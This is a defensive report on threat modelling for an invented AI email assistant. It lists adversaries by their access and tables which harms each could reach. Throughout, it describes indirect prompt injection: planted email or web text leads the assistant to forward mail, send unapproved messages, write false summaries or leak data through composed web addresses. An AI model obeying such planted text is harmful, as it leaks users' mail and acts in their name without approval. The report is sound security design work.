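# Threat analysis by adversary access: working out what each attacker of an AI product could bring about

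## What threat modelling is and why one attacker is not enough

Threat modelling means studying a description of a system, preferably before the system is finished, to find out how someone could break or misuse it and what to do about that. The Threat Modeling Manifesto, written by fifteen practitioners, defines it in *What is threat modeling?* as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". Microsoft has had written methods for it since 1999, according to Adam Shostack's 2008 paper *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, which he wrote while in charge of the practice there.

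Security people use "threat" for both the attacker and the thing that might go wrong, as Shostack noted, and according to *A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* there is no agreed standard for a "threat model" either. In this report, a threat model is a written account of what the makers of a product want to protect, from whom, and what could go wrong.

### The four questions

*Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises threat modelling around four questions. The first is "What are we working on?", which a team usually answers with a data flow diagram, a drawing of the programs, data stores and people in a system and what passes between them. Shostack prefers "working on" to "building" because a team that asks what it is building tends to reopen every part it has already finished. The second question is "What can go wrong?", which is worded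 loosely enough that executives and programmers can both answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat.

In answer to "What are we going to do about it?", a team can mitigate a risk, eliminate it (often by dropping a feature), accept it, or transfer it to someone else. "Did we do a good job?" covers whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Manifesto's version requires only a "good enough" job, which suits organisations that are just starting, but Shostack thinks it distracts from the long term.

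None of this prescribes a method. Analysis by adversary access is one way to answer "What can go wrong?", and it requires the answer to "What are we working on?" to state exactly who can access which part. The same framework applies to products built on language models. In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) asks the four questions about such products and finds that ordinary data flow diagrams can represent a language model without extension.

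### An assistant that reads company mail

A software vendor might sell other companies an assistant that reads an employee's mailbox and the employer's documents, searches the web, and sends email for the employee. In this example, the vendor runs the language model on its own machines. The product is invented, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a nearly identical "enterprise AI assistant" among its examples from real red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker.

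The assistant has six parts that matter for security.

| Part | What it is |
|---|---|
| Model weights | The learned numbers that make up the model; whoever holds them can run and alter it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that go to the model ahead of each request |
| Document index | A searchable store of the customer's documents, from which the assistant fetches passages |
| Tools | Functions the model can call, such as searching the mailbox, searching the web or sending an email |
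| Logs | Records of requests, fetched passages and answers, which the vendor keeps for finding faults |
| Settings | Each customer's choices about which data and tools the assistant may use, and for whom |

Who hosts the model affects what belongs in the threat model. The Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* separates companies that train a model, companies that operate one, and companies that call someone else's over the network. The vendor here operates a model, so the weights sit on machines that its staff can reach. If the vendor called another firm's model instead, it would remove the weights from its diagram and have to add that firm's staff.

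Five kinds of people could attack the assistant's users, or could have their access taken over by someone who would. An *outside author* has no account but can send an email or publish a page that the assistant will read. A *signed-in user* is a customer's employee with an ordinary account. A *customer administrator* sets instructions and connects data and tools for one customer. A *component supplier* is an outside firm that can change one part the vendor (the product's maker) installs, such as a model file or a connector (the code that links the assistant to a mail system). A *vendor engineer* has access to production machines and logs.

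### Assets, adversaries and access

An asset is anything worth protecting. In *Reinvigorate your Threat Modeling Process*, Shostack limits software assets to things an attacker wants to read, tamper with or disable, and warns against treating every box on the diagram, such as a web server, as an asset. For the assistant, the obvious assets are mail, documents and model weights. Microsoft's security team would add less tangible ones, including users' trust and the integrity of the actions an AI system takes, because in its experience teams tend to under-protect them.

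An adversary is a person, group or component that the analyst assumes will act against the interests the product should protect. The US government definition reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* covers only individuals, groups, organisations and governments. Including components lets the analyst ask what a tampered connector could do without first deciding who tampered with it.

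The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2017) defines access as the ability to make use of any resource of an information system. An adversary's access position is everything that adversary can read, write, run or control when the attack begins.

An adversary's access is different from what it knows about the product, though analysts easily confuse the two. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memory of AI agents (models that act through tools), separates them. Its internal adversaries are employees, contractors and business partners, who know colleagues' names and current projects, while its external adversaries have only public information. Neither group can call the agent's programming interface, change its memory store or take over the user's account. The insiders write more convincing messages but have the same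 access as the outsiders. Likewise, a customer's former employee who emails the assistant is still an outside author, though a well-informed one.

An adversary's resources are its skill, money, time and staff, and they are distinct from its access. A wealthy intelligence service that has no account on the assistant may well buy one or break into one, but an analysis should show that as a further step.

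A trust boundary is a line in the system where data or commands pass between parts that its makers trust differently. In Shostack's 2008 paper on Microsoft's practice, the two sides of the line run at different privilege levels. Shostack now says just "boundary" because some learners got stuck on the word "trust", according to the Shostack + Friends Blog post *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*. One such boundary lies where a stranger's email enters the text that the assistant's model processes. This boundary is hard to enforce, though it is easy to draw. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of language-model products to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel, which means a sentence in an email can work as a command.

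### Outcomes and techniques

"A customer's mail reaches an outsider" is an outcome, a harmful end state described without saying how it came about. Indirect prompt injection is a technique, a way of bringing an outcome about. An outside attacker writes an instruction into an email or web page, the assistant reads it during a legitimate task, and the model follows it. According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks, the attacker needs only the ability to change content that the model will take in. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instruction to the model.

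Techniques need to be distinguished from goals because neither determines the other. NIST's chart of attacks on generative AI lists some techniques several times because they can serve different goals. An outside author might use indirect prompt injection to get the assistant to forward mail, send a colleague a false payment request, or give the employee a misleading summary. Mail can also reach an outsider without injection if an engineer copies it from the logs or a supplier ships a connector that duplicates every message.

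A team that lists "prompt injection" as a threat, installs a filter and crosses it off has dealt with one route to a harmful outcome and may never have written down the outcome itself. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, similarly criticises surveys that sort threats by type of attack. They group under one label attacks that need defences in quite different parts of the system, so a designer cannot tell from the label where a control should go. A list of outcomes also stays current for longer, because researchers publish new attack techniques all the time, while the things that must not happen to a customer's mail change mainly when the product does.

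### Where an analysis starts

Guides to threat modelling usually offer three starting points. An analyst can start from assets, listing what is valuable and asking how someone might compromise it. *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) recommends this approach for AI systems. An analyst can also start from the system diagram and ask what could go wrong at each element and boundary, or start from attackers and use their capabilities to work out what they might do.

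Analysis by adversary access starts from attackers but reads their capabilities from the diagram, so it relies less on guesses about motive and temperament. It has no standard name, and no single standard prescribes it from end to end. The questions come from Shostack, the diagram and its boundaries come from practice at Microsoft, and the separation of an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge comes from NIST. Writing a separate profile for each attacker comes from recent research on agents. Someone defending such an analysis to an auditor can cite a published source for each of these pieces, but not for the way they are combined.

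### What goes wrong with a single attacker

Suppose the vendor adds one defence. The assistant must get the employee's confirmation before it sends anything to an address outside the company. How well does this protect the customer's mail?

Asking the user to confirm each email probably helps a good deal against the outside author, because the planted instruction has to get past a person as well as a model. It does nothing against a signed-in user who wants to pass company mail to a competitor, because that user will confirm. A customer administrator may be able to switch the confirmation off in the settings. It also wouldn't stop a doctored connector from copying mail to the supplier's own server, or an engineer from reading the logs, because neither needs the tool that sends email. The defence's value therefore differs for each adversary. A writer who considers only "the attacker" can reach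 only one verdict, which depends on how strong an attacker they happened to imagine.

Several recent research papers assume a weak adversary. In *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), the adversary is an outsider who uses public interfaces and has no access to weights, source code, training data or internal infrastructure. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an adversary who can influence some of the content an agent reads, and rules out any compromise of the weights, the host machine, the orchestration layer (the software that connects model and tools), the account with the model's provider, or the logging system. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) is broader, with four scenarios in which the adversary controls the user's request, outside content, the agent's memory or an installed skill, but the adversary cannot alter the model or the software around it in any of them.

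These choices are sensible for an experiment. A narrow assumption lets researchers measure one thing, and an attack is more worrying if it succeeds from a weak position. The choices cause problems when a product team copies them into its own threat model. *The Claws in Plain Sight* excludes nearly the same access that the vendor engineer has through their job. If the assistant's makers adopt those exclusions, nobody asks how much customer mail the logs contain, how long the vendor keeps it or which staff can open it, and the team can still conclude that the product withstands "the attacker".

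Borrowing attackers from the wider literature does not solve this problem. Chu sorted 116 papers and found a lot of work on prompt injection and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its own restrictions), but far less on supply chains. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026) does better than most by giving one agent separate attacker profiles. Its external content attacker can only plant material for the agent to read, while its supply chain attacker may be able to run code among the agent's plugins. But the paper still assumes that no attacker can compromise the trusted computing base, the core on which all the other protections depend, and a vendor engineer may well work inside that core.

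If the team instead assumes that "the attacker" has the weights, the production machines, the logs and the administrator's settings all at once, every defence fails on paper, including the confirmation step, which such an attacker could remove. The team then can't tell a control that would stop nearly every outside author from one that would stop nobody. A compromise doesn't help either, because an attacker with an outsider's anonymity and half of an engineer's access matches no one the vendor will ever face. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires people to test its vault. The testers could use lockpicks to break in as burglars or personnel files to deceive the staff, and a bank that tests for the wrong kind of attack can come away with a false sense of security.

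There is still a serious argument for assuming the worst, though it is largely about what an attacker knows rather than what they can access. NIST observes that researchers have a history of publishing defences tested against relatively weak adversaries, which more powerful attacks then broke. It wants new defences tested against strong attacks that adapt to them, and it values "white-box" testing, in which the attacker knows the system completely, as a check against the worst case. The vendor can, and probably should, assume that the outside author has read the system prompt and knows exactly how the filter works, without also assuming that they can log in to a production server. The model's weights are an exception, because assuming complete knowledge of the model means assuming that the attacker has the weights and can therefore run and alter it.

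## Listing the adversaries by what each can reach

To list adversaries by access, an analyst goes through the system diagram. For each part, and for each outside source that feeds the product, the analyst writes down who can read it, write to it, run it or control it. The analyst then treats people with the same access to every part and source as one adversary, whatever their jobs or motives.

Reading a part means obtaining its contents, and writing to it means adding to them or changing them. Running it means making it do its work, as when a user sends the model a request. Controlling it means being able to decide how it works or who may use it, for instance by replacing its code or switching it off. Someone who controls a part can often read, write to and run it too, but not always. For example, an administrator may be able to disconnect a mail system without being able to read the mail.

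The Trike framework of 2005 starts from a similar table, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University describes as a matrix with a row for every actor and a column for every asset. Each cell has four parts, for creating, reading, updating and deleting, and the analyst marks each one as allowed, disallowed or subject to rules. The institute thought Trike's scoring scales too vague for a formal method, but the matrix works without them. Trike's matrix records what the designers intend to allow, so for this analysis it needs to be changed to record what each actor is able to do. If the vendor's policy forbids engineers to open customers' mail but their passwords would still open it, the entry should be "read".

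OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, an archived guide from a non-profit foundation for software security, fills in similar tables for a college library's website. The tables cover assets and entry points, which are the interfaces through which an attacker could interact with the product or supply it with data. An AI product needs both, since an outside author can reach only the entry points. The guide also assigns access levels to software, including one for the web server's process and one for each of two database accounts, so a reader can see what an attacker would gain by taking over a program.

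A large product may have hundreds of parts, and nobody will read a table with a row for each. TRAIL, a procedure from the security firm Trail of Bits (2025), reduces the work by grouping components into zones. Analysts place a boundary wherever a security control separates two components, or should, and components that share boundaries form a zone. They then pair connections with the actors who might abuse them, concentrating on connections that cross a boundary. An access table can use the same zones as rows, provided that everyone who can reach one component in a zone can reach the others. Zones also make the table easier to maintain. For a system still under development, *Continuous TRAIL* (Trail of Bits, 2025) recommends updating the zones, actors, connections between zones and security assumptions, and returning to individual components once the system is stable.

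### The access table for the mail assistant

The table below covers the assistant's six parts and the two places where outside text enters, mailboxes and the public web. Because the product is invented, some entries rest on assumptions that a real team would have to check. The administrator also has an ordinary account. The engineer can both inspect and change production machines. The component supplier provides the mail connector, which runs on the vendor's machines and carries mail for every customer that uses it. A dash means the adversary has no access at the start of an attack.

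| Part | Outside author | Signed-in user | Customer administrator | Component supplier | Vendor engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web pages | Write | – | – | – | – |
| Mailboxes | Write, by sending mail | Read and write own | Read and write own; control the connection | Read and write whatever the connector carries | Read and write, if production machines hold the keys |
| Model weights | – | Run | Run | – | Read, write, run |
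| System prompt | – | – | Read and write own company's part | – | Read, write |
| Document index | – | Read permitted documents; write shared ones | Same, and control which sources go in | – | Read, write |
| Tools | – | Run | Run; control for own company | Control the mail connector | Control |
| Logs | – | – | – | – | Read, write |
| Settings | – | – | Control for own company | – | Control for every customer |

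The scope of an adversary's access matters as much as the type of access. A signed-in user and an engineer can both read mail, but the user can read only a single mailbox, while the engineer can read mail from every customer.

To fill in the mailbox row, the vendor has to know where the assistant keeps the keys it uses to open mailboxes, which the six-part description left out. If the keys are on production machines, an engineer can read mail without the logs, and deleting the logs sooner would help less than the vendor might hope. The vendor should add the keys to the diagram as a separate part.

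Only the access an adversary starts with belongs in the table. A signed-in user may be able to coax the system prompt out of the model, but that would be the result of an attack, which a defence might prevent. If the analyst enters "read" for the signed-in user, the prompt counts as exposed from the start, and the analysis can't show any benefit from the defence.

The weights row depends on where the model came from. If the vendor had built on a model with public weights, every column would be marked "read", although only the engineer could alter the vendor's copy. In *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis for the security firm NCC Group, Brauchler (2024) points out that an attacker who has the same model and can guess the system prompt can rehearse attacks on a private copy without alerting anybody.

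### Access is not a ladder

Adversaries cannot always be ranked from weakest to strongest, because two of them may each have access that the other lacks. The OWASP guide numbers its access levels, but its website administrator can create users and read the audit data, which its database administrator cannot, while the database administrator can read login details that the website administrator cannot. Defending only against the adversary ranked highest, such as an engineer, could therefore miss something that a lower-ranked one can reach.

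The adversaries' positions form a partial order. One position is at least as strong as another when it includes everything in the other, but in some pairs neither position includes the other. In the mail assistant's table, the customer administrator ranks above a signed-in user because the administrator has everything that user has and more. The outside author and the signed-in user can't be ranked this way. The outside author can't run the assistant or search the document index, but can publish a page that any customer's assistant may fetch in a web search, while nothing a signed-in user types into the assistant goes to the public web. The administrator and the connector's supplier can't be ranked either, since the administrator can change a single company's settings and the supplier can read many companies' mail.

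An attacker who can only write text that an AI product reads can still accomplish a lot. According to Trail of Bits' *threat modeling* page, the firm's audit of the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser found four prompt injection techniques that could extract private Gmail data.

I would keep the positions separate at this stage, even when one person holds several, and combine them when the analysis reaches pooled access. A signed-in user can also publish a web page, as can everybody else in the table, but they do that from the position of an outside author. If the analyst adds the outside author's access to every column, every adversary can do whatever an outside author can, and it becomes hard to see which outcomes the company account contributed.

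The order saves some work. If position B includes everything in position A, anyone at B can bring about whatever someone at A could. A's outcome set, meaning all the outcomes an adversary could reach from that position, is then a subset of B's. The analyst can therefore copy the signed-in user's outcomes into the administrator's list and look only for the additions. The analyst can't do this with the outside author and the signed-in user, because neither position includes the other.

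### What the published lists are good for

An analyst can check a draft table against several published lists, though none of them can replace it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems which its non-profit publisher still updates, has four techniques under the heading "AI Model Access":

- *AI Model Inference API Access* means legitimate use of the interface through which programs send requests to a model.
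- *AI-Enabled Product or Service* means reaching the model indirectly, by using a product that contains it.
- *Physical Environment Access* means influencing the model by altering the place where it gets its real-world data.
- *Full AI Model Access* means complete knowledge of the model's architecture, its parameters and the categories it works with.

The list helps a team find forgotten routes to the model. MITRE notes that many products rely on the same few models, so an attacker can look for weaknesses through a public interface and then use them against another product. An outside author with no account on the mail assistant might well practise an attack this way. But the four techniques concern the model, and much of the mail assistant lies outside it. An engineer who reads the logs needs none of them. The outside author's route to the assistant doesn't fit them either, because sending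 someone an email is not using the product. Physical access is the closest match, since it also changes what the model takes in, but it concerns data from the physical world. MITRE covers planted text elsewhere in the catalogue, as a form of prompt injection.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), is closer to an access table because it lists capabilities. For generative AI it lists four: control of some of the training data, query access to the model, control of resources the model takes in while running (such as documents and web pages), and control of the model's parameters. The outside author has resource control without query access, so this list also supports the view that access does not come in levels that each include the ones below. A public fine-tuning service can provide model control by letting a customer alter a model's behaviour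 without seeing its weights, which is a good reason to list read and write access separately.

For predictive AI, such as a classifier that sorts images, Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities. Training data control, model control and query access appear again. The others are control of the data the finished model is run on, control of the source code, and "label limit", meaning whether the attacker can choose the labels on poisoned training examples. A team whose product contains a spam filter or a fraud detector as well as a language model should use both lists.

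The taxonomy grades attackers' knowledge separately. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, perhaps of the architecture but not the parameters, and a black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works. The analyst can note the level beside each adversary's name. The level shouldn't change any entry in the table except in the weights row.

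*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, lists five classes of adversary: the external attacker, who has no special access and uses the agent like a normal user or through public channels; the malicious content provider, who controls something the agent may read; the supply-chain attacker; the insider or developer; and the compromised service, such as a mail account or database that the agent trusts. This is probably the best of the lists for a first draft, because the classes are recognisable people and firms. It also suggests an adversary that the running example lacks, someone who takes over the assistant's search engine and could choose the results for every customer at once.

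| Adversary in the example | MITRE's access technique | Capability in Vassilev and colleagues | Class in Dehghantanha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside author | None fits well | Resource control | Malicious content provider |
| Signed-in user | AI-enabled product or service | Query access | External attacker |
| Customer administrator | AI-enabled product or service | Query access, resource control | Insider or developer |
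| Component supplier (connector) | None | Resource control | Supply-chain attacker |
| Vendor engineer | Full AI model access | Query access, resource control, model control | Insider or developer |

None of the lists separates all five adversaries. The taxonomy gives the same capability to the outside author, who can send mail to the assistant, and the connector's supplier, who can read everyone's mail. The survey puts the customer administrator, who can reach a single company's data, in the same class as the vendor engineer, who can reach every company's data.

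### When to split and when to merge

Each adversary in the table requires a full pass through the rest of the analysis, so an extra column is worth adding only if it could change the result. Adversaries should therefore share a column unless their outcome sets differ.

Two people with identical entries have the same outcome set, so the analyst can safely group them. People with different entries might also have the same outcome set, so the first list is provisional until the next step, which works out the outcomes.

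People who send email and people who publish web pages should share one "outside author" column if the assistant handles both kinds of text alike, with the same tools available. Their text arrives by different routes, but either person could get the assistant to forward mail or mislead the employee, so separate columns would list the same outcomes. Splitting the column would be correct if the vendor disabled the sending tool whenever the model's input included a web page, because only the email sender could then make the assistant send anything.

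The OWASP guide similarly distinguishes an anonymous visitor from one who has entered an invalid password, and lists neither as able to reach any asset. The distinction adds nothing to a list of adversaries, since any visitor can type a wrong password, though it may help someone trace how the login page works.

Merging the outside author with the signed-in user would be the opposite mistake. The survey's external attacker comes close to this, since it covers both ordinary users and people who supply the agent with links. That is reasonable for a public chatbot, because anyone can become a user in a minute. The mail assistant's users, by contrast, are employees of a customer, and they can search internal documents and confirm their own outgoing mail. A team that merged the two might conclude that the confirmation step protects documents from "external attackers" when it only hinders attackers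 without an account.

Suppliers also differ in what they can reach. The firm behind the connector can copy mail to its own server. A firm that supplies the model file can change how the model behaves and, depending on the file format, may also be able to reach the vendor's machines. Brauchler notes that models saved in Python's "pickle" format can run arbitrary code when a program loads them, while the safetensors format holds only numbers. A supplier of pickle files may therefore be able to do most of what an engineer can, so the file format affects which suppliers belong in the same group.

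The rule depends on how precisely the analyst describes the outcomes. If the analyst writes "customer mail leaks" without saying whose or how much, the administrator and the engineer may end up with the same entry and look as if they should be merged. A difference in likelihood doesn't justify a split. A thousand strangers and one determined stranger can share a column, with a note on their numbers and resources that the team can use when it ranks the threats.

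### Innocent users and stolen accounts

Some people carry out an attack without meaning to. In an indirect prompt injection, an employee starts the process, but an outsider chose the content, so the attack goes in the outsider's column and the employee doesn't need a new one.

In a harder version, the employee enters the attack. Brauchler describes attackers who find a prompt that reliably produces a harmful response and then persuade other users to submit it, or use a malicious web page to make those users' browsers submit it. The outside author's words then arrive as a user's request, which the assistant may trust more than an email. The analyst should add a conditional entry, "write, if a user pastes it", to the outside author's column. The request runs with the permissions of whoever pastes it, so an administrator's paste could reach company-wide tools that an ordinary employee cannot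 use.

A thief who signs in with an employee's password has the same entries as the employee, so under the rule they count as one adversary. MITRE observes that legitimate credentials make an intruder harder to detect and may allow the intruder to create more accounts. An employee with the same permissions would have the same advantages. The thief probably knows less about the company and has less to lose, but neither difference affects what the account can reach. The analysis lists the theft as a further step, like the purchase of an account.

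The analyst needs to ask which account the thief has stolen. Someone who takes over only a supplier's mailbox can't run the assistant, but they can send it mail. They belong in the same column as outside authors, unless the assistant gives more weight to known senders.

### Counting the model as an adversary

Brauchler's method, Models-As-Threat-Actors, puts the language model on the list of adversaries. Anyone who can get text into a model, directly or through a document, can influence what it does, and designers can't rely on the model to restrict its own behavior. They should therefore give the model only what they would give an attacker.

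The main reason for doing this is that the model's column shows the most an outside author's text can do by working through the model. In the mail assistant, the model can read the mailbox of whoever is asking, search the index and run the tools, but it can't open the logs or change the settings. The team can check this limit without predicting any prompt injections. Dehghantanha similarly holds that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The survey still counts the model's weights among the trusted components, which is consistent with that view because a vendor can protect the weights from tampering and still distrust what the model produces.

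But following the advice literally would rule out the product, because nobody would give an attacker an employee's mail, and an assistant that can't read mail is no use. Brauchler accepts that the safest design, in which the model only takes in a user's data and returns an answer, is too limited to last. The fallback is to restrict the model to what the current user is allowed to see. This helps against a signed-in user who wants a colleague's documents, but much less against an outside author who wants the employee's own mail, since the employee is allowed to see all of it.

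For that case Brauchler suggests dividing the work between two models. One takes the user's requests and can use tools. The other reads untrusted text and can do nothing else, and ordinary code inserts its output into the final answer without the first model ever seeing it. A hostile email could then corrupt its own summary but could not make the assistant send anything. But the assistant could no longer act on what an email says, which is a large part of what people want it to do.

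Treating the model as an adversary also risks bringing back the single attacker under another name, because strangers, users and suppliers all work through it. A threat such as "the model leaks mail" leaves out who has to do what first, so the team can't rank it or tell whether a given defence addresses it. It seems best to give the model a column, use it as the upper limit on what anyone could do through the model, and assign each outcome to the person whose text or file would cause it.

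An AI model can also cause harm without any attacker. Brauchler gives the example of a factory where a model decides when conditions are dangerous enough to stop production. The model might fail to stop it, and the remedy is a separate check for conditions that engineers already know to be dangerous. The mail assistant could likewise misread a request and send a confidential file to the wrong company. If the threat model is meant to cover such failures, the AI model counts as a separate adversary under the splitting rule, because some outcomes it can cause don't belong to any person in the table.

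## Working out what each adversary could bring about

Once the access table is finished, the analyst takes the adversaries one at a time and asks, for every asset, whether that adversary could disclose it, alter it, block other people from using it, or misuse it, meaning use it for a purpose its owner forbids. For each yes, the analyst writes a sentence describing the harmful end state.

The outside author might use a hostile email to make the assistant disclose an employee's mail, since the assistant can read the mailbox and send messages. The outside author can't use the assistant to alter old mail, because its tools can't edit or delete messages. The outside author could block mail in a limited way, if the assistant skips a message the employee needed, and could also misuse the assistant to send mail in the employee's name. The analyst should record that old mail can't be altered and why,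 because a later version of the product may well add a delete tool.

### Wording an outcome

"An employee's mail reaches someone outside the company" is a better description of an outcome than "An attacker uses prompt injection to exfiltrate data," which names a technique and doesn't say whose data it is or who suffers. A simple test is whether the sentence would still be true if the adversary had used a different method.

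The analysis needs to name a victim because many alarming things that models do harm nobody in particular. Companies that pay outsiders to report security problems have had to make this distinction. OpenAI (2026) pays for cases where an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information, but not for a jailbreak that only makes a model rude. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's programme excludes prompt injection itself but pays for results such as leaked data or changes to a victim's account. An older document, Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, is stricter about manipulated training data. If someone manipulates the data to influence what a victim sees, the report counts only if the model's output then changes the victim's account or data.

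Vassilev and colleagues point out that in an indirect prompt injection, a third party mounts the attack and the model's primary user is often the one harmed. For the mail assistant, the victim could also be the user's employer, a colleague, a stranger or the vendor.

The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, separates outcomes from methods. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) explains that the standard calls an adverse consequence for a road user a "damage scenario", its potential cause a "threat scenario", and the deliberate actions that lead to it an "attack path". An outcome, as this report uses the word, is close to a damage scenario.

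In *EBIOS Risk Manager* (2019), a method from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, teams list "feared events" for each business asset in the first of five workshops and don't discuss attackers until the second. That order has some merit because a list drawn up with no attacker in mind is less likely to contain only the attacks that make the news. But it can miss harms that only an attacker with unusual access could cause. Few teams would think of the logs, for example, until they consider the engineer as an adversary. It's probably best to draft the list once, add to it while considering each adversary, and check every addition against the adversaries already considered.

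### Checking the list for gaps

The NIST taxonomy sorts the objectives of attacks on generative AI into four kinds, which make a good check on a draft list.

| Objective | What the attacker seeks | An outcome for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | To disrupt other users' timely and consistent access | A company's staff lose the assistant for a day |
| Integrity violation | To make the system fail at its intended task and produce what the attacker wants | An employee relies on a false summary |
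| Privacy compromise | Unauthorised access to restricted information, including the model's weights | An employee's mail reaches someone outside the company |
| Misuse enablement | To get round technical restrictions that the owner has placed on use | A stranger loses money to a letter the assistant wrote against the vendor's rules |

If an adversary has nothing listed under one of these headings, either that adversary can't do that kind of harm or the analyst has forgotten something. Misuse is easy to forget because its victim may have no connection with the product.

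The four kinds don't cover every outcome. Suppose a stranger's email sets the assistant running long searches all night, and the customer pays by use. The customer gets a larger bill, even though nobody loses access, the answers are correct, nothing leaks, and the vendor has no rule against long searches. Vassilev and colleagues list attacks on a model's energy use and speed under availability, which covers the delay but not the bill.

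ISO/SAE 21434 can fill some of this gap. According to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), the standard rates damage as safety, financial, operational or privacy, each on four levels from negligible to severe. The financial category includes the bill, and the safety category includes physical injury, which matters for a model that controls machinery. None of the four obviously covers embarrassment. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) ask about reputation in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's product teams, which considers whether an attacker could damage the company's reputation by forcing a product to carry out specific actions.

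### Assuming that the model will do whatever its tools allow

Many of the answers depend on how the model reacts to hostile text, which nobody can predict reliably. Analysts therefore usually assume that if an adversary can get text into the model's input, the model may make any call its tools allow, with any contents, and write anything in its reply. They still assume that the ordinary code around the model works, so the model can't use a tool that nobody has connected, and the confirmation box still appears.

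Vassilev and colleagues describe this as an option for designers because current defences don't fully protect against prompt injection. In its guide, Microsoft similarly tells teams to assume, earlier in a model's life, that an attacker has compromised both the training data and its provider.

The main argument for the assumption, as for giving the model its own column in the access table, is that it puts a limit on the worst result, whatever technique the attacker uses. Going through the tools one by one can also turn up routes that the team had overlooked. The mail assistant asks for confirmation before it sends email outside the company, but it also has a web tool. If that tool will open any address the model composes, the model could send text from an email to an attacker's site by including it in the address. Researchers have made models leak users' uploaded files in much this way, but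 an analyst who goes through the tools can find the hole without having heard of the attack.

Assuming the worst makes every threat look severe. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which adapts a car-industry method to energy storage systems, has a similar problem for a different reason. Its analysis identified 37 threats and rated how bad each would be, but not how feasible, because feasibility depends on data from a particular site. As a result, every threat needed treatment. The paper calls this the conservative choice and also lists it as a limitation. The limitation is serious for a team with a fixed budget, because the analysis doesn't help the team decide which threats to treat first.

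Under this assumption, improving the model also doesn't change the analysis, even if the vendor trains the assistant to ignore nine planted instructions out of ten. OpenAI's bounty, by contrast, accepts a prompt injection only if it works at least half the time. That threshold is reasonable for deciding which reports to pay for, but it would be a bad rule for deciding what an adversary can reach. An email that works one time in ten is still a problem for a company with 500 employees, because the sender can write to all of them. It seems better to keep the assumption when deciding what is reachable and consider success rates later, when the team ranks the threats.

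### Three labels

Most of the "everything looks severe" problem goes away if the analyst replaces a plain yes or no with one of three labels.

An outcome is *permitted by design* for an adversary when the vendor intends that person to be able to bring it about. For example, an administrator who switches the assistant off for a whole company deprives the staff of the service, but doing so is part of the administrator's job. Such an outcome can still be harmful. No technical defence will stop it, so a vendor that dislikes the result has to change the product.

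An outcome is *reachable if a named control fails* when something prevents it, and the analyst has to name that control in the entry. If two controls matter, the analyst should also record whether one failure is enough or both have to fail. If the analyst can't name a control, the entry is "no control", and these entries are usually the most useful in the analysis.

*Unreachable by design* means that nothing connects the adversary's position to the asset, so the adversary can't reach it, whatever the model does, unless somebody builds a new connection. Teams will be tempted to overuse this label. It doesn't apply when only a permission check blocks access, because a bug or a changed setting could defeat the check. The right entry in that case is the name of the check.

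### The outcome table for the mail assistant

The table assumes the confirmation step and five more controls, all invented like the rest of the product:

- The *address rule* lets the web tool open only pages that a search has returned.
- The *spending cap* stops the assistant for a company that reaches its monthly limit, which the company's administrator can raise.
- The *output filter* is a separate program that looks for fraudulent text in what the model writes.
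- *Usage monitoring* looks for accounts that send unusual numbers or patterns of requests.
- The *sandbox* keeps the supplier's mail connector away from the logs and the weights on the same machines.

Each entry gives the label, or the control that would have to fail. Between two controls, "or" means that one failure is enough, while "and" means that both have to fail.

| Outcome | Outside author | Signed-in user | Customer administrator | Component supplier | Vendor engineer |
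|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's mail reaches someone outside the company | Confirmation or address rule | Own mail: permitted. A colleague's: confirmation or address rule | No control | No control | No control |
| A colleague receives an email that its named sender never approved | No control | No control | No control | No control | No control |
| An employee relies on a false summary | No control | No control | No control | No control | No control |
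| A company's staff lose the assistant for a day | No control | No control | Permitted | No control | No control |
| A company pays for computing it has no use for | Spending cap | Spending cap | No control | Spending cap | No control |
| A stranger loses money to a letter the assistant wrote against the vendor's rules | Output filter and confirmation | Output filter | Output filter | Output filter | No control |
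| A rival trains a model on the assistant's answers | Confirmation or address rule | Usage monitoring | Usage monitoring | No control | No control |
| A company's stored requests reach an outsider | Unreachable | Unreachable | Unreachable | Sandbox | No control |

Twenty-three of the forty entries are "no control", including all eight in the vendor engineer's column. Vendor engineers probably face no controls in many real products either, where a few people can do anything and the company relies on their honesty. If the vendor required a second engineer to approve each session on a production machine, all eight entries would change.

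No control prevents any of the five adversaries from causing an unapproved email or a false summary. Unapproved emails are possible because the assistant asks for confirmation only when mail leaves the company. A stranger's message, or a paragraph that a signed-in user adds to a shared document, can therefore lead the assistant to email the accounts department in a manager's name. If the vendor extended confirmation to internal mail, those two adversaries would face a control, but the other three could bypass it, as they already can for outside mail. False summaries are harder to deal with because people usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original.

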